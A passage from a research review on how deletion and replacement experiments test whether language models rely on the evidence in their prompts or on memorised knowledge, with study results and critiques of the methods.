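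A classifier that reads Llama's internal states does nearly as well without any removal, and choosing the right words to remove adds only about 0.02. Removal helps more for Qwen, raising the score from 0.762 to 0.853. It also helps more on unfamiliar subjects. Tong and colleagues trained the classifier on scientists and tested it on athletes, musicians and buildings. Adding the effects of removal to the internal states raised the average score across the three models from 0.725 to 0.852.

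Keyword removal worked least well on arithmetic. Tong and colleagues suggest that errors in multi-step calculations often arise across the whole calculation rather than from one misleading phrase. The structure of the problems may also contribute, since most numbers in a word problem are needed to solve it, and deleting one can make it unsolvable whether or not the original answer was right. SelfCheckGPT did better on arithmetic, scoring 0.790. In a separate test, it scored 0.783 alone and 0.821 when combined with keyword removal.

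### Four types of error

To explain why no detector is best everywhere, Tong and colleagues divide errors into four types and match each with a kind of detector. The percentages are each type's share of the wrong answers, and a few answers fitted no type:

| Error type | What goes wrong | Suitable detector | ScientistQA, facts known | TriviaQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge deficit | The model doesn't know the answer | Resampling or internal states | 14.6% | 37.4% | 21.0% |
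| Wrong knowledge | The model has learned something false | Checking against outside evidence | 0% | 47.6% | 7.2% |
| Context distraction | The model knows the answer, but the prompt leads it to another | Keyword removal | 57.0% | 11.2% | 47.1% |
| Unstable inference | The answer changes from one attempt to the next | Resampling or internal states | 26.0% | 2.4% | 20.0% |

They assigned the error types by giving the model a simpler probe of the required knowledge and then generating six new answers to the original question. For ScientistQA and TriviaQA, they classified an error as wrong knowledge if the correct probe answer had a probability below 0.25, and as a knowledge deficit if the probability was between 0.25 and 0.75. Above 0.75, they classified the error as context distraction if at least five of the six new answers were wrong, and as unstable inference if two to four were.

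The error types don't predict the detector's results very well. Keyword removal should work best where context distraction is common, but the detector's highest score for Llama was on TriviaQA, where only 11.2% of the errors were of this type. Its lowest was on GSM8K, where nearly half the errors were.

How the probes work may be part of the reason. The GSM8K probe gives the model the calculations from the correct solution with the results removed, so a model that can do the arithmetic but sets it up wrongly passes the probe. If it keeps making the mistake, the error counts as context distraction even though no phrase distracted it. Tong and colleagues describe the types as patterns of behaviour rather than identified causes, and warn against comparing the percentages across question sets.

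### What the detector requires

Unlike AGSER, the classifier needs labelled answers for training. It also needs a rival answer. ScientistQA and TriviaQA supplied one right and one wrong candidate, and for DROP and GSM8K a language model wrote the rival. A version without a rival usually did worse. With Llama, that version's AUROC was 0.866 on ScientistQA questions with known facts and 0.896 on TriviaQA. With Qwen on DROP, removing the rival lowered AUROC from 0.907 to 0.728.

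Like AGSER, the detector works only on open models. Tong and colleagues outline a version for closed models that would edit the prompt and compare the written answers, but they haven't tested it. The full method is also slow, taking about 74 altered prompts and 2.7 seconds per question in their timing test. Using attention to shortlist spans cut the time by 37% with little loss of accuracy.

The detection tests used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, all small open models from 2024. Hu and colleagues found that much larger models also fail to use facts they have learned, but no one has tested whether a single keyword is responsible in those models.

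## Experiments that remove evidence of known importance

Keyword removal starts by measuring which words affect the model's answer. An experimenter can instead start from the task, by choosing a question that requires a particular piece of text, removing that text and checking whether the answer changes. This method doesn't use salience scores to choose the text, so a misleading score can't distort the result. Like other trial removals, it works on closed commercial models.

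The effect of removing needed evidence is easier to interpret if the experimenter also tests removing text that the answer doesn't need. *Does the Selected Object Reach the Reader?* (2026) removed the needed passage for 64 questions, which lowered exact match, the share of answers identical to the reference answer, by 77.6 points. For 59 of these questions, the study also tested removing a passage of similar length that didn't contain the answer instead, and exact match was 81.4 points higher than with the needed passage removed. The drop therefore came from the missing evidence and not from the shorter prompt. The size of the drop isn't typical, because the study selected questions that were answered correctly in earlier runs only when the passage was included.

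Researchers can also ask the question with no passages, to measure what the model can answer from memory. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) includes this condition for 1,000 questions. It also replaces the five relevant passages with five that a search system ranked highly but that lack the answer, so the prompt still contains five passages on a similar subject.

### Language puzzles with one example missing

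In *Load-Bearing Context*, Majmudar and Filatova (2026) applied the method to puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad. Each puzzle gives phrases in an unfamiliar language with their English translations, and the solver must work out the rules and translate new phrases. The setters intend the examples to supply everything a solver needs, so in principle nobody has to know the language.

The study used 53 puzzles in 52 languages, with an average of 16 examples each. Majmudar and Filatova made two shortened versions of each puzzle, one without a randomly chosen example and one without the example whose loss should damage the most questions. To find that example, they calculated a Question Damage Score:

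D_Q(j) = |{q_r : some word φ_i in F_r has F_ij = 1 and Σ_ℓ F_iℓ = 1}|

F_ij is 1 if example j contains word i, and 0 otherwise. F_r is the set of words from the examples that also appear in question r or its correct answer. The score of example j is the number of questions r for which F_r includes at least one word that appears in example j but in no other example.

A puzzle in Pali, an ancient Indian language, has six examples and eight questions. Counting only the Pali words, the formula gives these scores:

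| Example | Translation | Needed words found only here | D_Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. mahāmatto nisīdati | The minister sits down. | mahāmatto, nisīdati | 4 |
| 2. mahāmattam upasamkamanti | They visit the minister. | none | 0 |
| 3. samano tathāgato hoti | The philosopher is enlightened. | samano, hoti | 3 |
| 4. samane attham pucchanti | They ask the philosophers the meaning. | samane | 1 |
| 5. upāsako pucchati | The disciple asks. | pucchati | 2 |
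| 6. loko mahāmattassa | the minister's world | none | 0 |

Example 3 scores 3 because two questions need *hoti* ("is") and another needs *samano* ("philosopher"). Majmudar and Filatova illustrate targeted deletion with example 3 and mention only the two questions about *hoti*. By their formula, however, deleting example 1 does more damage, so it should be deleted instead.

The score counts a word as lost even if a solver could rebuild it. Without example 1, no example contains *mahāmatto*, but a careful solver could combine the stem *mahāmatt-* from examples 2 and 6 with the ending *-o* from examples 3, 5 and 6. Two of the four questions counted as lost without example 1 therefore remain solvable. The score also leaves out some questions that do become unsolvable. A solver can't derive *nisīdanti* ("they sit down") without *nisīdati*, but the formula doesn't count the question that requires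 it because no example contains the exact word *nisīdanti*.

A solver can recover even *hoti*. One question asks for a translation of *rājo gāmassa devo hoti*, and the puzzle supplies the words for "king", "village" and "god". A solver who works out "The king of the village ... god" can guess that the missing verb is "is". The other damaged question asks for the Pali for "The meaning of the world is god", where the solver can then copy *hoti* from the first question.

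Majmudar and Filatova acknowledge that word parts can recur and describe the score as an approximation. By their count, 46 of the 53 puzzles have at least one example that some question depends on, and in the other seven, no question depends on any single example.

### Small drops and few abstentions

They gave the puzzles to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash in March 2026. The instructions told each model to use only the supplied information and to write "N/A" for any question it couldn't solve. The average scores, as a share of questions answered exactly right, were:

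| Model | Full puzzle | Random example removed | Targeted example removed | All examples removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.425 | 0.407 | 0.406 | 0.173 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.313 | 0.241 | 0.293 | 0.151 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.730 | 0.697 | 0.662 | 0.270 |

Targeted deletion lowered the scores by only 2 to 7 points. The design should produce a small drop, because most questions in a puzzle don't depend on the missing example. If a deletion removes evidence needed for two of eight questions, it can lower the score by at most 0.25.

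With 53 puzzles, the drops for GPT-5.4 and Claude could be due to chance (p = 0.42 and 0.56 in a test that compares each puzzle with its shortened version), but Gemini's drop is unlikely to be (p = 0.005). Claude's drop was larger with random deletion than with targeted deletion, the opposite of what the Question Damage Score predicts, which also suggests noise.

The models rarely abstained on the 106 shortened puzzles: GPT-5.4 did so on two, Gemini on six and Claude on 30. These counts seem to include puzzles where a model declined only some of the questions, since the averages imply that Claude and Gemini still earned marks on them. Both of GPT-5.4's abstentions were on a puzzle whose full version it had also declined, so neither was a response to missing information.

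Claude's abstentions don't match the damage to the puzzles either. It abstained on 13 full puzzles and on 15 after each kind of deletion, but not always on the same puzzles. After random deletion, ten of the 15 were new, so Claude had stopped abstaining on at least eight puzzles that now contained less information. Majmudar and Filatova attribute the new abstentions to the deletion, but many of them may be ordinary variation between runs.

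One reason for the lack of abstentions may be that so much of each puzzle remained. Models answer more often when the prompt contains something close to the evidence they need. In *CLADE* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 83.8% of questions when the web page gave no hint of the answer, but on 55.3% when the page gave only the answer's general category. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) found a similar effect after removing the passage that supported a legal answer. Models abstained about 95% of the time when the remaining passages were random, but only 74% to 77% when a search system had chosen passages on a related subject.

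### Doing as well without the evidence

Majmudar and Filatova also used the models as judges. Each judge received the full puzzle, its answers and a shortened version, and had to decide whether the change invalidated the answers. Of the 53 targeted versions, Gemini judged 34 unsolvable, Claude judged 28 and GPT-5.4 judged 23.

Gemini had judged a version unsolvable for 37 puzzles, and on 21 of these it scored at least as high on such a version as on the full puzzle. Majmudar and Filatova give this as 21 of 53, but the other 16 puzzles couldn't qualify because Gemini hadn't judged any version of them unsolvable. Gemini's score rose on seven of the 21. It went from 0.700 to 0.900 on the Cherokee puzzle after targeted deletion, and from 0.310 to 0.540 on a puzzle in Karelian, a relative of Finnish, after random deletion.

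They find these rises hard to reconcile with a model that derives its answers from the examples. But a whole puzzle counts as "unsolvable" if the deletion damages even one of its questions. The Cherokee scores suggest that the puzzle has ten questions, and that Gemini answered seven correctly before the deletion and nine after. If the deletion damaged only one question, Gemini could have failed that one and answered the other nine correctly, so the rise doesn't prove that it answered anything the remaining examples couldn't support. In the other six puzzles, the rises after targeted deletion are consistent with one additional correct answer each.

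The 14 ties are not equally informative. One is a score of zero on both versions, which provides no evidence. Welsh and Swedish are more informative because Gemini answered every question correctly after the targeted deletion, including any the deletion had damaged. In Pali, it scored 0.88 (seven of eight questions) on every version, so it must have answered at least one damaged question correctly.

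Several explanations fit these cases, and Majmudar and Filatova don't choose between them:

- **Recall of the puzzle.** The Olympiad publishes its puzzles and answers, so the models may have seen them in training.
- **Knowledge of the language.** A model that can translate Swedish doesn't need the examples. This undermines the assumption that the puzzles are self-contained, at least for well-documented languages.
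- **Recurring word parts.** The remaining examples may contain the stem and ending of the missing word, as with *mahāmatto*.
- **Inference.** The model may guess the missing word from the rest of the sentence, as a solver could with *hoti*.

Chance is another possible explanation. The study ran each version once, using default settings, and never repeated the full puzzles to measure how much scores varied between runs. The individual results give a rough idea of this variation. Across both kinds of deletion, Gemini's score fell on 27 of the 54 versions it judged unsolvable and on 16 of the 52 it judged solvable. Its score therefore fell more often on versions it judged unsolvable, but it also often fell when Gemini judged that nothing essential was missing. The same variation should also raise a few scores.

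Researchers could separate some of these explanations by comparing Gemini's answer to each damaged question with its answer when the prompt has no examples. If Gemini is correct both times, it can probably answer that question from memory. If it is correct only when the other examples are present, that points towards word parts or inference. Memory isn't enough on average, since removing every example lowered Gemini's score by 46 points.

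### Removing the documents a model cited

Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Reranker*, found a much larger effect from removal. They had trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions from retrieved documents and cite the ones it used. To check whether its answers depended on those documents, they ran the model three times on each question: with all the retrieved documents, without the documents it had cited in the first run, and with only those documents. The exact-match scores, in percent, were:

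| Questions | All documents | Cited documents removed | Only cited documents kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Google searches) | 46.9 | 20.4 | 47.3 |
| HotpotQA (combining two facts) | 38.8 | 12.2 | 38.5 |
| Bamboogle (indirect questions) | 39.6 | 15.3 | 40.1 |

The cited documents score well on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency, as those terms are used for classifiers. Removing them lowered the score by 24 to 27 points, or 57% to 69% of the original. Keeping only them changed the score by no more than half a point, which is less than one question on Bamboogle, a set of 125 questions.

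The test is a hybrid, because it removes the documents that the model itself cited. Sun, Jiang and colleagues conclude that correct answers depend critically on those documents. That is a fair conclusion about what the model needed, but it doesn't confirm that each citation shows where an answer came from. The model chose its citations after reading everything, and it probably cited the documents that state the answer. Any reader who didn't already know the answer would struggle without them.

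The study also lacks a control that removes the same number of uncited documents. The keep-only test partly makes up for this, since it removes every uncited document and the score hardly changes.

Some of the answers that remained correct may have come from memory. Before its extra training, Qwen2.5-7B scored 13.4% on Natural Questions, 18.3% on HotpotQA and 12.0% on Bamboogle without any documents. Its HotpotQA score was higher than the 12.2% the trained model reached with the uncited documents. Those documents may have misled the trained model, or the instruction to answer only from the documents may have kept it from using what it remembered. The comparison is only approximate because the training also differed.

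### Why the two studies differ

The puzzle study and the document study removed very different shares of the evidence. The puzzle study removed one example out of 16 on average, and most questions could be answered without it. The document study removed the documents that the model had cited for each question. When Majmudar and Filatova removed all the examples, Gemini's score fell further than any score in the document study.

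The remaining text also differed in how much it could help. The examples in a puzzle follow the same grammar, so several may show the same stem or ending. Documents about different people or events share no such system, so if the document that gives the date of a battle is removed, the others contain no rule for working out the date.

The choice of what to remove also matters. The Question Damage Score matches exact words and can select an example that a solver could reconstruct. A model that cites documents can recognise a relevant passage whatever its wording, but the model tested here had been trained for that task, with a reward based mostly on correct answers plus a bonus for citing two documents. The results might be weaker for a model without that training.

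For these reasons, the studies don't give conflicting estimates of how much language models rely on their prompts. A puzzle study would match the document study more closely if it scored only the damaged questions, after checking by hand that nothing else in the puzzle supplied the missing word.

### Removing the whole document

Removing the whole document avoids having to choose the right passage. In *MGAL*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this with questions about long United Nations reports. Twelve models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, averaged 0.73 with the report and 0.31 without it.

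The questions had four options, so a model that knew nothing would score about 0.25. If a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest at random, then:

accuracy = k + (1 − k)/4

An accuracy of 0.73 corresponds to k = 0.64, and 0.31 corresponds to k = 0.08. On this simple assumption, the models could answer only about 8% of the questions without the report. The true share may be lower, because a model can rule out implausible options rather than guess at random.

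The questions that models still answered correctly without the report were about well-known facts, such as the 2030 target date for malaria goals. The models got details specific to a report wrong. Asked when an initiative on strategic guidance began, a model chose 2030, apparently from the UN's 2030 Agenda, instead of 2016. Asked how many obstacles the report identified, the model chose "many" instead of two.

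This is strong evidence that the models needed the reports for most of these questions. It doesn't identify which passage mattered or show that the models used the reports for facts they already knew.

### Measuring how much of the benefit a model recovers

A model can fail to find evidence that is in its prompt. Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, measures this by asking each question under four conditions: with no evidence, with the full context, with a few retrieved passages, and with only the passages known to contain the answer. The last condition removes other text that might distract the model.

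Xia combines the scores into a ratio called ONCU, for oracle-reference normalized context utilization:

ONCU = (S_c − S_no) / (S_oracle − S_no)

S_no is the score with no evidence, S_oracle is the score with the isolated evidence, and S_c is the score in the condition of interest. A ratio of 1 means the model gained as much from this condition as from the isolated evidence, and a ratio of 0 means it gained nothing.

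On 200 questions from HotpotQA, Qwen3-14B scored 0.301 with no evidence, 0.689 with the full context and 0.795 with the isolated evidence, measured by word overlap with the correct answer. The ratio for the full context is:

(0.689 − 0.301) / (0.795 − 0.301) = 0.388 / 0.494 ≈ 0.79

The model therefore recovered about 79% of the available benefit. With retrieved passages it scored 0.558, which gives a ratio of about 0.52, probably because the search step missed some of the facts the model needed to combine to answer these questions.

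A system's score with the evidence should be compared with its baseline score without it. Xia gives the example of two systems that both score 0.60 with the evidence, but without it one scores 0.10 and the other 0.50. The evidence added 0.50 to the first system's score and only 0.10 to the second's, a difference that the 0.60 scores alone don't show.

The ratio makes sense only if the isolated evidence raises the score. Xia calculates it for groups of similar questions and then averages the groups, leaving out any in which S_oracle is no higher than S_no. For Qwen3-14B, this excluded ten of the 38 HotpotQA groups, all consisting of questions that compare two things. In those groups, the model averaged 0.742 with no evidence, 0.729 with the full context and 0.703 with the isolated evidence. Both the full context and the isolated evidence lowered the score, but the formula would give (−0.013)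 / (−0.039), or about 0.33, as if the model had recovered a third of the benefit.

Xia also tested artificial documents of different lengths, placing the evidence at ten positions from beginning to end. The full-context ratio for Qwen3-14B fell from 0.98 at 4,000 tokens to 0.62 at 8,000, 0.30 at 16,000 and 0.15 at 32,000. The ratio stayed near 1 with retrieved passages, so the model could use the evidence when it was easy to find.

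These figures may not measure how well the model searches a long text. Two other models had almost the same ratios as this one at each length, and the ratios halved when the length doubled from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens. This would happen if the software had passed the models only about 4,800 tokens of each document, whatever its length. Xia reports setting the limit to 32,768 tokens, so this is only a suspicion, but the ratio can't show whether a model overlooked the evidence or never received it.

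### What removal can and cannot establish

If removing the needed text lowers accuracy much more than removing an equal amount of other text, then the model's success on those questions depended on the needed text. This conclusion requires no assumptions about attention or the model's other internal workings. It applies to the set of questions as a whole, because a single answer can change by chance.

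If accuracy doesn't fall, the experiment shows much less, because the model may use the text when it is present and still be able to answer without it. For the same reason, an ONCU of 0.79 doesn't mean 79% of the answers came from the context. A question the model can answer without evidence adds nothing to the ratio, even if the model took the answer from the passage when the passage was present.

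The experimenter can also misjudge which information is needed to answer, either by relying on exact words, as in the puzzles, or by missing a second copy of a fact.

Researchers can reduce the role of memory by asking about facts that changed after the model's training ended. For *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) collected 225 such facts, including football transfers and changes of chief executive. They also ran the removal test in reverse by giving a model evidence it had failed to look up. In 50 checks of sports claims, Gemma 4 31B accepted the outdated claim 14 times when it had to find the relevant page with a search tool, and never when the page was in the prompt. The smaller Qwen3-8B accepted 16 of 49 outdated claims when it had to search, and still accepted 8 when the page was in the prompt.

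Models can sometimes guess even new facts. Without search, GPT-5.6 Luna correctly answered 24 of 103 open questions about them (23.3%), so some answers would still be right no matter which document was removed.

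## Experiments that replace the evidence instead of removing it

A model can still give an answer it has memorized, whatever is deleted from the prompt, so an experimenter can instead keep the document and change the fact it states, as Abbas and colleagues did. The document and the model's memory then lead to different answers, and the reply shows which one the model followed.

In the Sydney Harbour Bridge example, a model given a passage with the correct opening year answers "1932". The experimenter changes the year in the passage to 1937 and asks again in a fresh session. If the model now answers "1937", it almost certainly took the year from the passage, since few if any training texts give that date. If it repeats "1932", it is probably answering from memory, provided that nothing else in the edited passage points to the old year. For example, the model could still infer 1932 from a sentence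 about the bridge's fiftieth anniversary in 1982. An answer such as "1935" matches neither source and may mean only that the edit disrupted the model's answer.

### Swapped names, then and now

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues automated this kind of edit in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021). Their software finds questions whose answer is a name, place, date or number, and replaces that answer throughout the passage with another of the same type. In one edited passage, the United States declares war on Taiwan in 1917. When asked who the United States fought in the First World War, the model still answered "Germany".

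They counted only questions that the model had answered correctly with the original passage, and summarised the results as a memorisation ratio:

M_R = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

Here p_o is the share of edited passages for which the model gives the original answer, and p_s is the share for which it gives the substitute. The ratio leaves out all other answers. If a model gives the original answer 20% of the time, the substitute 50% and something else 30%, its ratio is 0.20/0.70, or 0.29, although half of its answers didn't follow the passage.

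Longpre and colleagues trained versions of T5 to answer questions from a passage. One trained on Google searches rarely gave the substitute answer more than half the time, and one trained on news questions gave the original answer up to 75% of the time. The ratio rose as model size increased from 60 million to 11 billion parameters.

A low ratio can mean that the passage overrode the model's memory, but *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) points out that the model may never have known the original answer. Longpre and colleagues' filter doesn't exclude such questions, because a model can answer correctly from the original passage without remembering the answer.

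Researchers still use swapped passages, but recent models mostly favor the passage's answer. *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues, 2026) tested two open models on a set of questions derived from the 2021 work. Qwen3-8B gave the passage's answer a higher probability than the alternative in 88% of cases, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did so in 83%. On another set of conflicts, the figures were 98% and 96%. The tests compared only two candidate answers, so they don't measure how often the models would have written a third.

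### How often one edit overturns a correct answer

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RAG-Stress*, first check what the model can answer by itself. Their test has three steps:

1. Ask each question without documents and note which ones the model gets right.
2. Pick a wrong answer of the same type, called the foil, and edit the one statement in the passage that gives the answer so that it supports the foil.
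3. Ask again with the edited passage and count how often the model gives the foil.

The misleading rate is the share of the questions noted in step 1 for which the model now gives the foil and not the correct answer. Zhou and colleagues measured it under two instructions. The strict one makes the documents the primary source of truth "even if the documents appear mistaken", while the soft one tells the model to prefer its own knowledge when the documents conflict with well-known facts. On trivia questions, the average rates for the fifteen systems were:

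| Systems | Strict instruction | Soft instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Seven models used through an API, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 | 21.9% | 9.8% |
| Four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters | 37.0% | 24.5% |
| Four search agents trained by reinforcement learning | 48.0% | 37.5% |

The strict instruction raised the rate for every system, by an average of 10.9 to 13.5 percentage points on the three main question sets. An increase was expected, since the instruction asks for the behavior the rate measures. The size of the increase matters more to anyone using the test, because changing one clause of the prompt more than doubled the API models' average rate.

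The answer's position in the passage also affects the strict rate. Zhou and colleagues moved the answer and kept the rest of the content the same. On the trivia questions, the average strict rate was 37.0% with the answer near the end, 31.4% near the beginning and 30.3% in the middle. A smaller check with confidence intervals confirmed the effect of the end position under the strict instruction, but not the full order of the three positions.

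The edits seem sound. Six people checked 1,000 of them, and 88.1% met all four criteria, which included fluency and whether the passage supported the foil. In a separate test of two models with about 8 billion parameters on 500 questions, the edits often caused the models to give the foil. On the questions they could answer without documents, the models gave the foil at most 0.3% of the time with the original passage, but 50% to 65% of the time with the edited one.

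These rates are well above those in the main experiment, where Llama-3-8B averaged about 38% under the strict instruction, compared with 64.5% here, possibly because the other documents in this separate test contained neither answer. If some of the unedited documents in the main experiment still supported the correct answer, they would have made the model less likely to give the substituted one. This is only a guess, because the questions and the version of the model also differed.

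The separate test also measured whether deferring to documents helps. On questions the two models had got wrong without documents, an unedited passage led them to the correct answer 70% to 73% of the time. This rate did not clearly differ between the instructions, even though the stricter ones made the models easier to mislead.

### Training that raises accuracy and weakens the response to evidence

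A model can become more accurate while responding less to changes in its documents. *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports this result for on-policy distillation, a training method in which a small student model writes its own answers and a larger teacher model guides its choice of each token. The main student was Qwen3-4B, and the questions were about research papers on language processing.

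For each question, they edited the fact that determines the answer, such as a number or the direction of a result, and updated any passages that depended on it. They then measured evidence bypass. Among the questions a model answers correctly with the original paper, this is the share for which it gives the same answer after the edit. The results were:

| Measure | Before training | Standard distillation | Distillation on paired documents |
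|---|---|---|---|
| Correct with the original paper | 49.0% | 52.4% | 51.9% |
| Correct with the edited paper | 44.5% | 39.2% | 42.7% |
| Evidence bypass | 20.1% | 35.8% | 25.9% |
| Abstains when the evidence is deleted | 22.0% | 14.4% | 19.1% |

An ordinary accuracy test would have shown only the 3.4-point improvement. Accuracy also rose on paraphrased papers, from 48.7% to 51.9%, so the student hadn't simply become sensitive to any change in the text. A second set of questions, taken from peer reviews, showed a smaller effect in the same direction.

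Bypass increased most on questions where the student most strongly favoured the original answer before training. Xu and colleagues divided the questions into quarters by the strength of that preference. Standard distillation raised bypass from 12% to 17% in the weakest quarter and from 29% to 49% in the strongest.

Their explanation is a short proof about training data. Suppose each question appears with only one document. Then for any model that uses the document to answer correctly, there is another that ignores it and makes the same predictions on every training example. Training therefore can't favour the model that uses the document.

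If each question appears with two documents that support different answers, a model that ignores the documents must give the same answer both times, so it can be right at most once. Training on such pairs kept 85% of the gain in accuracy and recovered about two thirds of the loss on edited papers (last column of the table).

A lower bypass rate doesn't always mean that a model responds better to the evidence. When Xu and colleagues added edited papers to standard distillation without directly rewarding the student for ranking the two answers correctly, bypass fell from 35.8% to 27.2%, but accuracy on the edited papers also fell slightly, from 39.2% to 38.5%. The student dropped some of its old answers without getting more of the new ones right. The bypass rates also cover different sets of questions, because each includes only those that the model answered correctly with the original paper.

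### What tips the balance

In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) used a single sentence to create the conflict. For example, a prompt states that the capital of Poland is London and then asks for the capital of Poland. They tested 31 open models on 47,299 such prompts about capitals, and on smaller sets about authors, athletes, companies and official languages.

Larger models tended to give the remembered answer more often. But some of the smaller ones, GPT-2 and the Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, couldn't name the author of any book in the questions even when the prompt contained no false statement. When these models repeated the false author from the prompt, it therefore didn't show that they favored context over memory.

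The wording of the question had a much larger effect. Qwen3-14B never gave the remembered capital when the prompt used a question-and-answer format. When the same false statement was followed by "Of course, the capital of" and the country's name, it gave the remembered capital in 95% of cases. Perhaps the phrase "of course" usually introduces common knowledge in the training text. A tester who used only one of these wordings would have reached the opposite conclusion from a tester who used only the other.

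Text unrelated to the question can also change the result. Fouilhé and colleagues inserted a paragraph about plant cells, roughly 128 tokens long, between the false statement and the question. The share of answers that followed the false statement rose from 29% to 93% for Pythia-2.8B but fell by 38.8 points for one of the Ministral models. Repeating the false statement once brought the share to between 85% and 97% for every Pythia model. Replacing the statement with a fluent passage that elaborated on it increased the share in all 31 models, though only slightly in some.

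All the models received raw text without the formatting normally used with chat models. This kept the comparison consistent, but the instruction-tuned models might behave differently in ordinary use.

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, argues that earlier studies disagreed because they tested different situations. He distinguishes three: the model sees a document by itself, it sees the document after committing to its own answer, or the task tells it which source to use. He put false sentences to five models, using 450 questions for the first two situations and 100 for the third. The percentages show how often each model gave the false answer:

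| Model | False sentence only | After giving its own answer | Told to use only the document | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 100% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 100% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 100% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 100% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 100% | 70.8% |

The last two columns appear to leave out responses that gave neither the false answer nor the correct one. If all 100 responses were counted, the "own knowledge" figures would be about 5% for Claude and GPT-5.5, 6% for Gemini, 41% for Llama and 63% for DeepSeek, and the effect of the instruction would still be very large.

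A subject's fame made a difference once a model had already given an answer. GPT-5.5 switched to the false answer for 94.6% of the most obscure subjects but 71.0% of the best known. Having already answered may not fully explain the lower rates in that column, since the second message also told the model that a new source disagreed. Reminding GPT-5.5 of its earlier answer in a single message had almost no effect, and it still followed the false sentence 98.2% of the time.

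That figure is far from the roughly 20% that Zhou and colleagues found for GPT-5.6 under their strict instruction. A lack of knowledge doesn't explain the gap, because GPT-5.5 was just as likely to switch on questions it could answer without help. The two studies used different models and questions. They also supplied different evidence, one a bare assertion and the other a set of passages with one altered statement, so neither figure is a fixed property of a model.

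### Being moved by a passage and having used it

A model that gives a false answer inserted into the passage may still have taken its original answer from memory, if it follows the passage only when the passage contradicts its memory.

*Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) offers some evidence on how often models notice a conflict. The most common pattern was "silent adoption", in which the model followed the conflicting document without mentioning a disagreement. A model that simply copies would do this, but a model can also register a conflict internally without writing about it. Gemini and two open models mentioned the conflict substantially more often in their reasoning than in the explanation they gave the user.

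Keeping the original answer is ambiguous as well, because the model may have read the edited passage and rejected it. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, models that pointed out the conflict to the user were much more likely to keep the remembered answer. They also resisted most on a set of openly counterfactual claims. Some of the false sentences in Jeripity Venkata's study were absurd, including one that said an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE was the father of the American politician Rand Paul. We learn little about how a model treats an ordinary document when it rejects a claim like this. Automatic swaps are prone to such errors, and people judged only 84% of Longpre and colleagues' ordinary swaps to be grammatical, compared with 98% of the original passages.

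Models don't always reject absurd evidence, however. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues, 2026) used 203 questions comparing medical treatments, along with reports of the relevant clinical trials. The study replaced the treatment's name throughout with a made-up word, an unrelated medicine, an object such as a bowling ball, or a poison. Nine models mostly drew the same conclusions as before. Even when the prompt encouraged scepticism, "uncertain" answers rose by an average of less than 13 percentage points for every model. The edits also changed the question, so the models had no remembered answer that conflicted with the trials, only general knowledge, such as that bowling balls don't treat disease.

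A doctor who read that heroin had improved patients' health would want to question the trial, and most users would want a model to do the same, but a replacement test would score that model as ungrounded. The soft instruction in *RAG-Stress* has the same problem, because a model that keeps its correct answer is following the prompt. Xu and colleagues warn against treating compliance with edited documents as a general measure of trustworthiness. Replacement scores are easier to interpret if testers also report the instruction and use edits that a reasonable reader could believe.

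Experimenters can avoid the conflict by using values that the model can't have memorized. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) makes two copies of a passage that differ in one fact, and gives each copy its own invented value for that fact. A model that reports the right value for each copy must have obtained it from the text. Because the model can't answer from memory, the test shows that it can read a passage when it has to, but not what it does when it already knows the answer.

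### Deletion and replacement on the same question

The bridge question shows where the two methods part. Each model below answers "1932" when it sees the original passage:

| How the model produced "1932" | Passage deleted | Year changed to 1937 |
|---|---|---|
| Copied it, and doesn't know the year | A guess or no answer | 1937 |
| Copied it, but also remembers the year | 1932 | 1937 |
| Recalled it, and ignores the passage | 1932 | 1932 |
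| Recalled it, but defers to a passage that disagrees | 1932 | 1937 |
| Copied it, but trusts memory if a passage disagrees | 1932 | 1932 |

Deleting the passage changes the answer only for the model that doesn't know the year. The other four could also answer from memory alone, so their answers stay the same. Replacing the evidence divides those four into two pairs, but each pair contains one model that copied the year and one that recalled it.

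Deletion and replacement give different results for models that remember 1932 but answer "1937" after the edit. Both results are correct, because a model can produce the answer without the passage, as deletion shows, and still change its answer when the passage is edited, as replacement shows.

Deletion and replacement can also disagree in the opposite direction. Suppose the prompt tells the model to answer only from the passage. If we delete the passage, the model declines to answer, which suggests that its answer depends on the passage. If we instead change the year in the passage to 1937, the model treats 1937 as a misprint and still answers "1932", which suggests that its answer doesn't depend on the passage.

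Xu and colleagues tested both deletion and replacement on the same papers, and the two methods gave very different impressions of the student model before training. When the evidence was deleted, the student abstained on only 22.0% of questions, which suggested that it depended little on the evidence. When the evidence was edited instead, the student was nearly as accurate as on the original papers, and it kept its old answer in only about a fifth of the cases where that answer had been right. The two measures aren't strictly comparable, since an answer given without the evidence may be a new guess rather than the old answer. Both measures got worse after standard distillation, so the methods agreed about the effect of the training.

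## Whether salience scores find the tokens the answer depends on

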